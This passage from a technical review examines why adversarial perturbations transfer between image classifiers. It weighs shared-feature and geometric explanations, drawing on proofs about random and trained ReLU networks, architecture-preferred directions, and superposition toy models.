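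Awad and colleagues trained all their robust convolutional networks with one recipe, but took the ordinary models from an existing collection whose training recipes probably varied. The CutMix result shows how much a training recipe can change transfer. Adversarial examples may therefore transfer well between robust models partly because those models were trained the same way, as the weak form of the geometric explanation would predict. Retraining the ordinary models with the same recipe, but without adversarial examples, would remove this difference.

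Architecture still affects transfer among robust models. The next table averages the full results by architecture family, and lower accuracy means more transfer. Each transformer-to-transformer figure comes from a single pair.

| Source and target | Both ordinary | Both robust |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| Transformer to transformer | 33.9% | 6.9% |
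| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4% | 19.3% |

Attacks built on a model from the other family left the target's accuracy higher than attacks from its own family did, by 14 to 19 points among ordinary models and 12 to 15 points among robust ones. Robust training made every combination of source and target family more vulnerable to transfer, but it hardly reduced the advantage of same-family attacks.

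Internal activations also become more alike with adversarial training. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether images that produce the same activations in one network also do so in another, using two ResNets and two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the ResNets shared many of these invariances, but with adversarial training, all the architectures did. This could contribute to gradient alignment, because networks that ignore the same changes to an image can be sensitive only to the remaining directions, though their gradients could still differ in sign.

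### How much ordinary models need to share

If robust features are the ones most widely shared, ordinary models may have only a small part of their gradients in common, but that can be enough for transfer. If two models' gradients each have a cosine of 0.3 with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. By the linear formula, a transferred attack then needs a step about 11 times as long as a direct attack. Many direct attacks on ordinary models succeed at 1/255 or less, so a transferred attack limited to 16/255 could work even though 91 per cent of each gradient's squared length is unrelated to the other model's gradient.

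The shared-feature explanation can accommodate this, but only by explaining why ordinary models share a direction at all, not most of what makes any one model vulnerable. This narrower explanation would also fit the success of sharpness-aware minimisation. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that the method makes a model's gradients more similar to those of other models, and Crawford and colleagues found that it makes model-specific weaknesses rarer while leaving shared ones about as easy to exploit. Shrinking the model-specific part of the gradients raises their cosine similarity even if the common part stays the same.

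The importance of robust features is also compatible with the claim that models share non-robust ones, because robustness depends on the size of the perturbation. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, the model that produced the most effective attacks on convolutional networks had been trained to resist perturbations of length up to 0.1. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, which allows a length of up to about 24 for a standard ImageNet photograph. A feature can easily survive a perturbation of length 0.1 and fail under one of length 24. Their "slightly robust" features may therefore be the predictive but brittle patterns that the shared-feature explanation requires.

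## Theory of alignment from architecture, starting weights and training dynamics

Architecture clearly affects how well perturbations transfer, but the experiments don't show how. A theory of shared adversarial directions has to explain both why small changes to the input in certain directions alter a network's output and why two networks would share those directions. Many proofs about adversarial examples explain only the first.

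Networks are brittle even before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with k hidden units and random weights:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

The weight vectors wᵢ have independent normal entries and a length of about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. The input x has d entries and length √d. The output and the length of the input gradient are both around 1, however large d is, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single step along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, and the length of that step stays roughly constant as d grows. An input with 3,072 entries has length 55, so a step of length 1 is about 2 per cent of the input's length. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer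 Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) to more activation functions.

There is no reason to expect these perturbations to transfer between networks. The input gradient is a sum of the network's random weight vectors with random signs, so the cosine between the gradients of two such networks is zero on average and typically about 0.018 in size. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues add that a single direction, the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, is adversarial for most inputs. They compare it to the "universal" perturbations found in practice, which work on many images and many networks. However, their direction works only across images, because a second network's different weights give a different sum.

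### Starting weights that survive training

Trained networks are not random, so a proof about trained networks has to show that some of the initial randomness survives. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for data confined to a flat subspace of the input space. Their network is

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

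with normally distributed starting weights wᵢ and fixed output weights uᵢ. Their result follows from the form of the training updates:

1. As in Kumano and colleagues' proofs, every update to wᵢ is a combination of training inputs.
2. All the training inputs lie in the subspace, so no update changes the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it. That part keeps its random starting value.
3. The input gradient at an image x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, which are the ones with a positive input. Its perpendicular part is therefore a sum of random starting vectors.

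If there are D perpendicular dimensions and half the units are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length about √(D/2d). For d = 3,072 and D = 2,500, this length is about 0.64, so the trained network is sensitive to changes that never occur in the data. This makes the dimpled manifold model precise for a flat image surface.

Melamed and colleagues do not compare two networks, but their argument extends to that case. Which units are active at an image in the subspace depends only on the weights' components in the subspace. Given the active units, the perpendicular part of the gradient is a sum of independent normal vectors, so it is equally likely to point in any direction in the D perpendicular dimensions. For two networks with independent starting weights, the cosine between these parts has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D, or 0.02 for D = 2,500. This holds even if both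 networks are trained on the same images, labels and batches. It also holds for deeper fully connected networks trained by plain gradient descent, because their first-layer updates are still combinations of training inputs.

Data on a flat subspace therefore makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations but lowers the overall alignment of their gradients. For example, if the perpendicular part contains 80 per cent of each gradient's squared length and is unrelated between networks, and the parts within the subspace have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine of the full gradients is about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

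If two networks share starting weights, however, their perpendicular parts are sums over the same random vectors and differ only in which units are active. If half the units are active in each network and the two active sets are unrelated, a quarter of the units are active in both, and the cosine between the perpendicular parts is about 0.5. The cosine approaches 1 as the active sets become the same. This holds even if the networks were trained on different labels, provided the data lay in the same subspace. This is the strong form of the geometric explanation, and the leftover starting weights correspond to the leftover weight of 50 in the earlier toy example.

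Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single perpendicular direction, built from the starting weights, changes the network's answer for any given image in the subspace with high probability. This theorem requires many more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units. With d = 3,072 and D = 2,500, its condition allows at most seven hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to a limitation of their proof technique. Their result about the gradient has no such limit.

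### How much starting weight is left

Weight decay shrinks the leftover part by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the size of the penalty on large weights, and no update restores it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, only 2 per cent would remain after 78,000 steps, or about 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks, using artificial data and handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool with perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace and with unrestricted ones, but had almost no effect on perturbations within the subspace.

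If leftover starting weights are a large part of the gradient, weight decay should make the gradients of independently trained networks more aligned. Demontis and colleagues found a higher cosine between the gradients of regularised networks than between those of unregularised ones. But the increase was much bigger for linear SVMs, whose solutions are combinations of training images with no starting weights left in them. Regularisation must therefore also align gradients in some other way.

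Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 dimensions contain 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10. The training images still vary slightly along the other 2,856, so training can change the weights along them. A direction with little variance can also be very predictive, like the second coordinate in the earlier two-coordinate example. Treating all the low-variance directions as empty would therefore exclude many of the non-robust features that the shared-feature explanation relies on.

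### Directions that an architecture prefers

The zero average cosine depends on the starting weights of a fully connected network favouring no direction in input space. Convolution and pooling, which shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values, break this symmetry. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the resulting preferences with very simple classification tasks. Each task used 10,000 greyscale images in which one direction v contained information about the class and everything else was noise. A linear classifier does well on such a task whatever v is. The convolutional networks fitted the training images nearly perfectly in almost every case, but for many choices of v they did badly on new images. Even DenseNet succeeded on only a few of the wave patterns used as v. Removing the pooling layers made the results much more uniform across directions.

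Pooling has this effect partly because shrinking the image makes some fine patterns look the same as coarse ones and adds them together, so noise in one can hide information in the other. Pooling also passes some patterns on more strongly than others, so the network learns them faster.

To find an architecture's preferred directions without training it, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generate many sets of random weights, compute the input gradient g for each and average the products of its entries:

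C = E[ g gᵀ ]

The eigenvectors of C, in order of their eigenvalues, are the *neural anisotropy directions*. The first is the direction in which gradients of the untrained architecture tend to be largest. The directions look quite different from one network to another, and test accuracy on the simple tasks falls steadily from the first direction to the last. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) computes them instead from how the input gradient changes with the weights. It finds no significant difference between averaging over images and using an input of all zeros, which supports the view that the preferences come from the architecture and not from the data.

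C also determines how similar the gradients of two untrained networks are. Divide its eigenvalues by their sum, so that they become shares λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Then

average squared cosine ≈ λ₁² + λ₂² + …

If half of the gradient's squared length is split equally among ten directions, the typical size of the cosine rises from 0.018 to about 0.16. The average cosine is still zero because reversing the signs of the final-layer weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite gradient.

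During training, labels can fix the sign of a preferred direction, since the architecture does not determine it. If the direction helps separate the training classes, independently initialized networks should all learn the same sign for it. The shared direction then depends on both the architecture and the data.

Two experiments with CIFAR-10 support this combined account by showing that an architecture's preferences help determine which predictive patterns a network learns. In one, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a small artificial signal to every training image that identified its class, and trained a ResNet-18. Accuracy on ordinary test images was very low when the signal lay along the most preferred directions, because the network had not learned most of the natural features. When the signal lay along the least preferred directions, the network learned those features almost as well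 as usual. In the other, they rotated all the images so that the most and least preferred directions swapped. The rotation loses no information, and several convolutional networks still fitted the training set, but their test accuracy was much lower.

If architecture influences which directions a network prefers, two networks with the same architecture should share more directions than two with different architectures, even when all the shared directions are useful features. Transfer experiments usually show this pattern. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not measure transfer or the cosine between trained networks' directions, so their results don't show how much of the pattern these preferences explain.

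### Boundaries along predictive directions

The same group also tested whether trained networks are brittle in directions that don't predict the label. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on points in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median shortest distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the predictive direction, 12.4 using any combination of the 99 noise directions, and 102 using only three noise directions chosen at random.

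They then used images, which they split into low frequencies (broad changes in brightness) and high frequencies (fine detail). A LeNet trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet both had boundaries close to the images at low frequencies and far away at high ones. To test whether the architecture was responsible, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the networks again. The close boundaries moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one.

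This is strong evidence against the strong form of the geometric explanation, which predicts that gradients keep their directions when the data changes. The mirroring was imperfect, so the architecture may still have a smaller influence. On CIFAR-10, the swap had no obvious effect because the boundaries were already about equally close at all frequencies before it.

Another test by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, comes closer to the subspace setting. They filtered the training images to keep only the lowest 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 frequencies. Across the three colour channels, this left 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions with no variation. A fully connected network trained without weight decay would keep its starting weights in those dimensions and could be brittle there. But a DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered images became very hard to fool with high-frequency changes, and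 its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about 3 points lower than usual.

Convolution may explain the difference. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of even a smooth image probably vary in all 27 directions. Training can then change every first-layer weight, even though the whole images lie in a subspace. Weight decay could also contribute. In either case, the subspace result does not reliably predict how much of a convolutional network's starting weights remains after training.

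Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also took a DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it for a few more passes on the filtered ones. Before this extra training, it classified only 27 per cent of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied heavily on fine detail. Afterwards, it too had lost its close decision boundaries at high frequencies. Sensitivities from earlier training can therefore disappear quickly when the new data puts strong pressure on the network to change. Fine-tuning on a new task may apply much less pressure, so this result doesn't rule out leftover sensitivities that could link models with shared pretraining.

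The group's two sets of findings are compatible. Networks seem to form close boundaries only along directions that separate their training classes, and when several directions do so, the architecture influences which of them the network uses. But a direction can separate the training classes without predicting the labels of new images. A network also needs boundaries to memorise wrong labels, as Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares showed.

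### Training that prefers a brittle function

The weak form of the geometric explanation requires a task where a robust function is just as accurate but training still leads to a brittle one. *Hold me tight!* contains a simple example. Points in 100 dimensions have two directions that each separate the classes perfectly:

- along the first direction, one class is at +ε and the other at −ε;
- along the second, the classes alternate, with one at multiples of 20 and the other halfway between them.

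A network that uses the second direction can keep every point 5 units from its boundary. A network that uses the first needs just one flat boundary, but it can keep the points only ε away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a fully connected network used the second direction when ε was below 0.2 and only the first when ε was above 0.5. At ε = 1, the trained network could be fooled by a change at most one-fifth the size needed to fool a network that kept every point 5 units from its boundary, although both networks classify every point correctly.

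The result was the same with new random seeds, so separately trained networks would share the brittle direction. The data alone doesn't explain why they use it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training is biased toward functions in which a straight path can connect points of the same class without crossing a decision boundary.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* gives a proof based on a different preference. It considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained for an unlimited time with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown what such training converges to once the network classifies every training image correctly. Apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a solution of this problem:

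minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

Here θ contains all the weights and biases. The solution need not be the best, but it satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Training therefore favours small weights, which for a linear classifier is the same as keeping the boundary far from the images. For a network with a hidden layer, favouring small weights can instead bring the boundary close to the images.

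The paper shows this with d mutually perpendicular training images of length √d, half labeled +1 and half labeled −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per image, both output the correct +1 or −1 for every image.

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the unit for image xⱼ | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Change needed to flip an answer | at least √d/2 | at most 2√2 |
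| The same, for d = 3,072 | at least 27.7 | at most 2.8 |

In the robust network, the bias keeps each unit switched off unless the input resembles that unit's own image, so a small change to the input can affect only one unit. But biases add to ‖θ‖², so the second network, which has none, is better by the training criterion. In that network, every image lies exactly at the point where all the other units begin to respond. A small step that moves the input towards all the images of the opposite class at once turns on d/2 units, half of the network. Each contributes only 4/d to the output, but together they change it by 2, from +1 to −1.

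The general theorem covers training images that are nearly perpendicular. It proves that every network training can converge to is vulnerable along one direction:

z ∝ Σ yᵢxᵢ

This is the same kind of sum as in Kumano and colleagues' first proof. It depends on the training set but not on the starting weights or the number of hidden units, so the same perturbation fools all these networks.

The theorem applies only to small training sets, with on the order of √d images if their directions are random. But in experiments with up to d^1.5 images, shifting images in the same direction still changed the answers for at least 92 per cent of the training set. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 barely affected the size of the shift needed.

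The labels in these experiments were random, so the shared direction could not predict the label of a new image. Networks with independent starting weights can therefore share an adversarial direction that is not a useful feature. But the direction comes from the training set, so networks trained on separate images with independent random labels would not share it.

### Clusters with a robust solution

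Frei and colleagues extend the proof to new images and much larger training sets by assuming that the data forms clusters. The k cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each image is a centre plus random noise, and all the images in a cluster have the same label. For example, the clusters could be different kinds of dog and cat, which the network only has to label "dog" or "cat".

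A robust network exists for this task. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with a bias that keeps the unit off for all other clusters. Its accuracy on new images is nearly perfect, and fooling it takes a change of more than √d/8. Training instead leads to a network that is just as accurate but vulnerable along

z ∝ Σ yⱼμⱼ

The size of the change needed is proportional to √(d/k), so the network becomes relatively more fragile as the number of clusters grows. Frei and colleagues explain this by comparing it to a linear classifier that uses all the centres at once. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and there is no noise, the robust network withstands changes of up to half the length of an image. The linear classifier fails at 1/√k of the image's length, which is a tenth for 100 clusters. A change along z moves the input slightly away from every centre in its own class and slightly towards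 every centre in the opposite class, and the classifier adds up these effects. The trained network isn't linear, but it is similarly sensitive to all k centres at once.

Two networks trained on separate samples share this adversarial direction if both samples are large enough to cover all the clusters. The networks can have different starting weights and numbers of hidden units. The theorem doesn't give the cosine between the networks' input gradients.

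The direction z is a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, because Frei and colleagues show that the sign of z · x gives the correct label for almost every new image. A model trained on adversarially relabelled images could therefore learn something true from perturbations along z. The strong form of the geometric explanation does not fit this case, because the direction changes with the labels. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, reversing the labels of a quarter of the clusters gives a new direction whose cosine with the old one is 0.5, and reversing half gives a cosine of zero.

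But the shared-feature explanation is incomplete here too. The data contains everything needed for a robust classifier, and using the brittle combination doesn't improve accuracy. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, is also accurate, but fooling it takes a change on the order of √d. The same data therefore produces a shared brittle direction under one learning procedure but not under another, consistent with the weak form of the geometric explanation.

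According to *Feature Averaging*, each hidden unit averages the cluster centres, so moving an image in the direction opposite to that average reduces the response to many clusters at once. The paper reports such averaging in experiments with artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and argues that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust. In the clustered task, this could mean giving each cluster its own label during training and combining the labels into two classes afterwards. If two networks trained this way no longer shared the direction z, that would be good evidence for the weak form, because the images and the final task would be unchanged.

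Real image collections are far from meeting the assumptions of the clustered-data proof. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the proof requires the cosine between any two centres to be below about 0.01. Even if the centres are exactly perpendicular, the noise in each pixel can be at most 0.017 when a typical pixel value is 1, so all the images in a cluster would look almost identical. The result may hold under much broader conditions than the proof covers, but no theorem shows that deep convolutional networks trained on photographs behave in the same way.

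### The difference between class means

In the last two proofs, the direction is the sum of the images or centres from one class minus the sum of those from the other. When the classes are balanced, it points the same way as the difference between the two class means. Anyone with the data can calculate this direction without training a model, so the idea can be tested on real images.

Tramèr and colleagues had already run such a test in 2017 on handwritten 3s and 7s. They moved every image a distance of 4 towards the mean of the opposite class. Some of the resulting images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still easily read the original digit.

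| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

No model's architecture, starting weights or training procedure influenced these perturbations, yet they fooled all four models on many images. This is direct evidence that the data can provide a shared adversarial direction. But the convolutional network, which most resembles the models under debate, made the fewest mistakes, so the difference between class means probably explains much less of the adversarial directions that deep convolutional networks share on photographs.

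Tramèr and colleagues also prove when a shift of this kind must fool a model. They treat the model as a fixed function φ that turns an image into a list of features, followed by a linear classifier with weights w. Two conditions are sufficient:

- In feature space, w has a positive cosine with the difference between the class means, and this cosine is much larger than the model's error rate.
- Shifting the image along the difference between the class means in pixels moves its features mostly along the difference between the class means in feature space.

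The measured cosines were between 0.51 and 0.79, so all four models met the first condition. The convolutional network did not meet the second, so it had learned features that respond differently to the shift. The theorem guarantees only that the shift fools a model with a probability above zero, so the table is a better guide to how often this happens.

Quadratic features satisfy the second of the two conditions on this task whatever the weights are. Tramèr and colleagues also found that any linear or quadratic model without a positive cosine had low accuracy. The data therefore forces any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model to share this weakness.

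The XOR pattern that Tramèr and colleagues added to the same digits breaks this link. Two pixels near the centre of each image have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Each pixel is as likely to be positive in a 3 as in a 7, so the pattern doesn't appear in the difference between the class means. However, the product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly.

Reversing the sign of the product is enough to fool the quadratic model, but the usual perturbation of the digit's shape no longer does. The model could still have used the shape, as it did before the change, but training led it to rely on the new pattern.

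This is consistent with the shared-feature explanation, which requires the models to have learned the same features. Two quadratic models trained separately on these images should still be vulnerable to the same change, because both can compute the product, which predicts the label perfectly.

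## Toy models in which data correlations set the shared geometry

Two networks can learn the same features from the data but arrange them differently inside. If an attack depends on the arrangement, shared features alone do not guarantee that it transfers. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes attacks depend on the arrangement. Toy models are well suited to studying this because the researcher knows all the features and can see how the network arranges them.

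### Seven classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network's input is a list of seven numbers, each giving the evidence for one of the classes A to G, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass this list through a two-dimensional hidden layer. It can do so by giving each class a direction, with the seven directions spaced evenly around a circle. The hidden activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the evidence for its class. The score for a class is the dot product of the hidden activity with that class's direction.

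Seven directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so evidence for one class changes the scores of the others. This is called interference. One unit of evidence for A adds 1 to A's score, but it also adds 0.62 to the scores of A's two neighbours and subtracts 0.90 from those of the two classes on the far side of the circle. The network still answers correctly when only one class has evidence. Interference causes mistakes only when several classes have evidence at once, so it causes few mistakes if such inputs are rare.

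An attacker can create such an input on purpose. The table shows the smallest change that makes B's score equal to A's, for an input that starts with one unit of evidence for A and none for the rest. Evidence can be negative.

| Class | Score before | Change in evidence | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.62 | +0.05 | 0.81 |
| C | −0.22 | +0.12 | 0.20 |
| D | −0.90 | +0.10 | −0.56 |
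| E | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| F | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.56 |
| G | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

The change has length 0.23, and only 11 per cent of its squared length is in the evidence for A and B. The rest is in the evidence for classes that are irrelevant to the choice between A and B, but whose directions happen to lie closer to one of them than to the other. After the change, A still has 0.95 units of evidence and no other class has more than 0.12, so the correct answer is still A. With seven hidden dimensions, the class directions could be perpendicular, and the smallest change that made the two scores equal would have length 0.71. That change would also make the evidence for A and B equal, so it would not be an adversarial perturbation.

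In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Their networks compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data might not reduce this vulnerability, since superposition can be the best solution when most features are usually absent. They also suggested that attacks might transfer between models if correlations between features determined how the features were arranged, but they did not test this.

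### The best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues did test it, on a task much like the one above. The input has a block of numbers for each class, most of them zero, and the label is the class whose block has the largest sum. Because they know the rule, they can work out the correct label again after any perturbation. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct label does not. The network is linear:

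h = Wₑx,  z = W_d h

Here h is the hidden activity, z is the list of scores, and row w_c of W_d is the direction for class c. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the scores of a target class t and the source class s by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. For a limited length, the perturbation that raises this difference most is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The same formula gives the changes in evidence in the table above.

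PGD perturbations matched the formula closely. The average cosine was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of zero.

This match is not a sign of superposition. In a linear network, the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two class scores. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted average of these gradients over all the wrong classes, so a high cosine mostly shows that one wrong class dominates the average. An independent replication in 2026 got cosines of 1.00 by continuing the attack after the network's answer first changed. It also found that targeted attacks fit the formula when the hidden layer had room for perpendicular directions, even though those attacks failed.

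Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes rose from two to eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 per cent for five classes to 33.5 per cent for twenty. The replication found the same steady decline. Stevinson and colleagues also report that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. This is compatible with the 92.0 per cent accuracy for five classes in five dimensions only if the remaining errors were ordinary mistakes or came from perturbations that also changed the correct label.

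### Correlated inputs and transfer

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues changed how the evidence for different classes occurs together:

- In the uncorrelated condition, evidence for each class appears independently.
- In the paired condition, each class has a partner whose evidence tends to appear at the same time.
- In the global condition, the classes form a ring. Each input has a random position on the ring, and classes near that position are more likely to have evidence.

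Each condition had ten networks trained from different random starts, and all 45 pairs were compared. Each network has a list of cosines between its class directions, and the similarity figures below are correlations between the lists of the two networks in a pair.

| Condition | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
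| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The seven-class example shows why correlations matter. If the classes are independent and equally common, any order around the circle works equally well. There are 360 orders that are not rotations or mirror images of one another, so two networks will rarely learn the same one. If A and B are neighbours in the source network and the target network has a random order, the cosine between the two networks' best A-to-B perturbations averages only about 0.18, compared with 1 when the data lead both networks to the same order.

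The 45 pairs in each condition come from only ten networks, so they are not independent, but the differences between conditions are very large. The replication also found that transfer and similarity rose together, although its figures for the paired and global conditions differed from the originals.

The immediate cause of transfer in these results is geometric, but the data determine the geometry. Common data features alone do not explain the results, because the networks in the uncorrelated condition all learned to use the same evidence from the same distribution, and attacks still hardly transferred. The strong form of the geometric explanation also fails, because the architecture and training procedure were the same in all three conditions and so cannot explain why transfer differed.

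A supporter of the shared-feature explanation can reply that the networks with uncorrelated inputs did not learn the same features. Each network relies on differences between its scores, which count as useful non-robust features, and networks with different arrangements compute different ones. But these score differences are the kind of mixture Nakkiran objected to. When inputs are uncorrelated, all the useful information in the difference between the scores of A and B comes from the evidence for A and B, and interference from the other classes adds only fragility.

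The reply works better for the global condition. If C is next to B on the ring and two places from A, evidence for C occurs with B more often than with A. If the network also places neighbouring classes close together, as the replication suggests, an attack that adds evidence for C to turn A into B uses a pattern that predicts the label. The shared-feature explanation is right about that case, which also has the most transfer.

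The toy model can also be applied to the relabelling experiment. If the targets are random, a simple new classifier, such as one that averages the inputs for each label, would copy the first network, including its interference, as in the proofs by Kumano and colleagues. This fits Gorton and Lewis's interpretation that the perturbations encode overlapping combinations of useful features. In the stricter version of the experiment, with small perturbations and fixed targets, the same classifier would learn mostly the visible evidence and give the shifted label, so the toy model doesn't explain that version.

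### How correlations shape the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks avoid interference by giving perpendicular directions to classes that often occur together. Other results suggest that this happens only when the hidden layer has enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features became perpendicular if possible and otherwise lay side by side. With even fewer dimensions, the network merged them into a single direction. In the replication, correlated features also stayed nearly perpendicular in wider hidden layers but collapsed onto a shared direction in narrow ones.

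Giving correlated features similar directions can help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress and then reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a network that gives the two words similar directions can use one to help reconstruct the other. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

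In a linear network of this kind, let W be the matrix that compresses the features into m dimensions, and Wᵀ the matrix that reconstructs them. The best WᵀW is the projection onto the top m principal components, which are the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. This solution depends only on the data distribution. As long as the data single out m directions, two fully trained networks will therefore have the same WᵀW whatever their starting weights, and will respond in the same way to every perturbation. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, any m perpendicular directions work equally well, so the data do not determine WᵀW. The global and uncorrelated conditions in the classification task differ in the same way.

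Adding a ReLU weakens the link between data correlations and geometry. With 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, a ReLU network learned the linear solution when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead stored the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference.

Weight decay pushes the network back towards the linear solution because that solution's squared weights add up to only m, whereas storing every feature at full strength and filtering out the interference needs a total close to the number of features. Prieto and colleagues saw this effect on real text. When they widened the hidden layer from 200 to 800 dimensions, clusters of related words weakened, and adding weight decay brought the clusters back. The training procedure therefore affects how strongly correlations in the data shape the geometry,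 so the weak form of the geometric explanation also has a role here.

### Why rotated copies share an attack

Two networks can have the same arrangement of classes but turn it to a different angle in the hidden layer. Stevinson and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to the best attack. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and suppose the second network has encoder QWₑ and class directions Qw_c. Its best perturbation is

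(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This is the first network's best perturbation. The individual hidden units may behave quite differently in the two networks, but the attack depends only on dot products between directions, which a rotation preserves.

The proof is not very surprising, because the rotation also cancels in the scores. The two networks therefore compute the same function of the input and must have identical input gradients. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that rotating all the weights of their toy network leaves its behaviour unchanged. The experiment by Stevinson and colleagues is more informative, because it shows that correlated data leads separately trained networks to nearly the same arrangement.

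The proof also requires the encoders to match, as well as the class directions. In a deep classifier, the best small perturbation at image x is J(x)ᵀ(w_t − w_s), where J(x) describes how the hidden activity changes with each pixel. Two classifiers might both place "cat" next to "dog" but detect cats through different pixel patterns. They would have the same geometry in the last layer, but their input gradients could be nearly perpendicular.

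### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared two lists:

- the predicted effect on each class, w_c · (w_t − w_s), which uses only the weights of the final layer;
- the observed effect, which is how far the perturbation pushes up each class's score according to that score's input gradient.

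The analysis excludes the source and target classes because any successful attack has to affect them in the predicted way. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and seed agreement is the correlation between the overlap patterns of networks with different random starts. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| Dimensions | Predicted and observed effects, correlation | Overlap | Seed agreement | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
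|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widens and the class directions overlap less. Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend with a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. When they instead raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions holding 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

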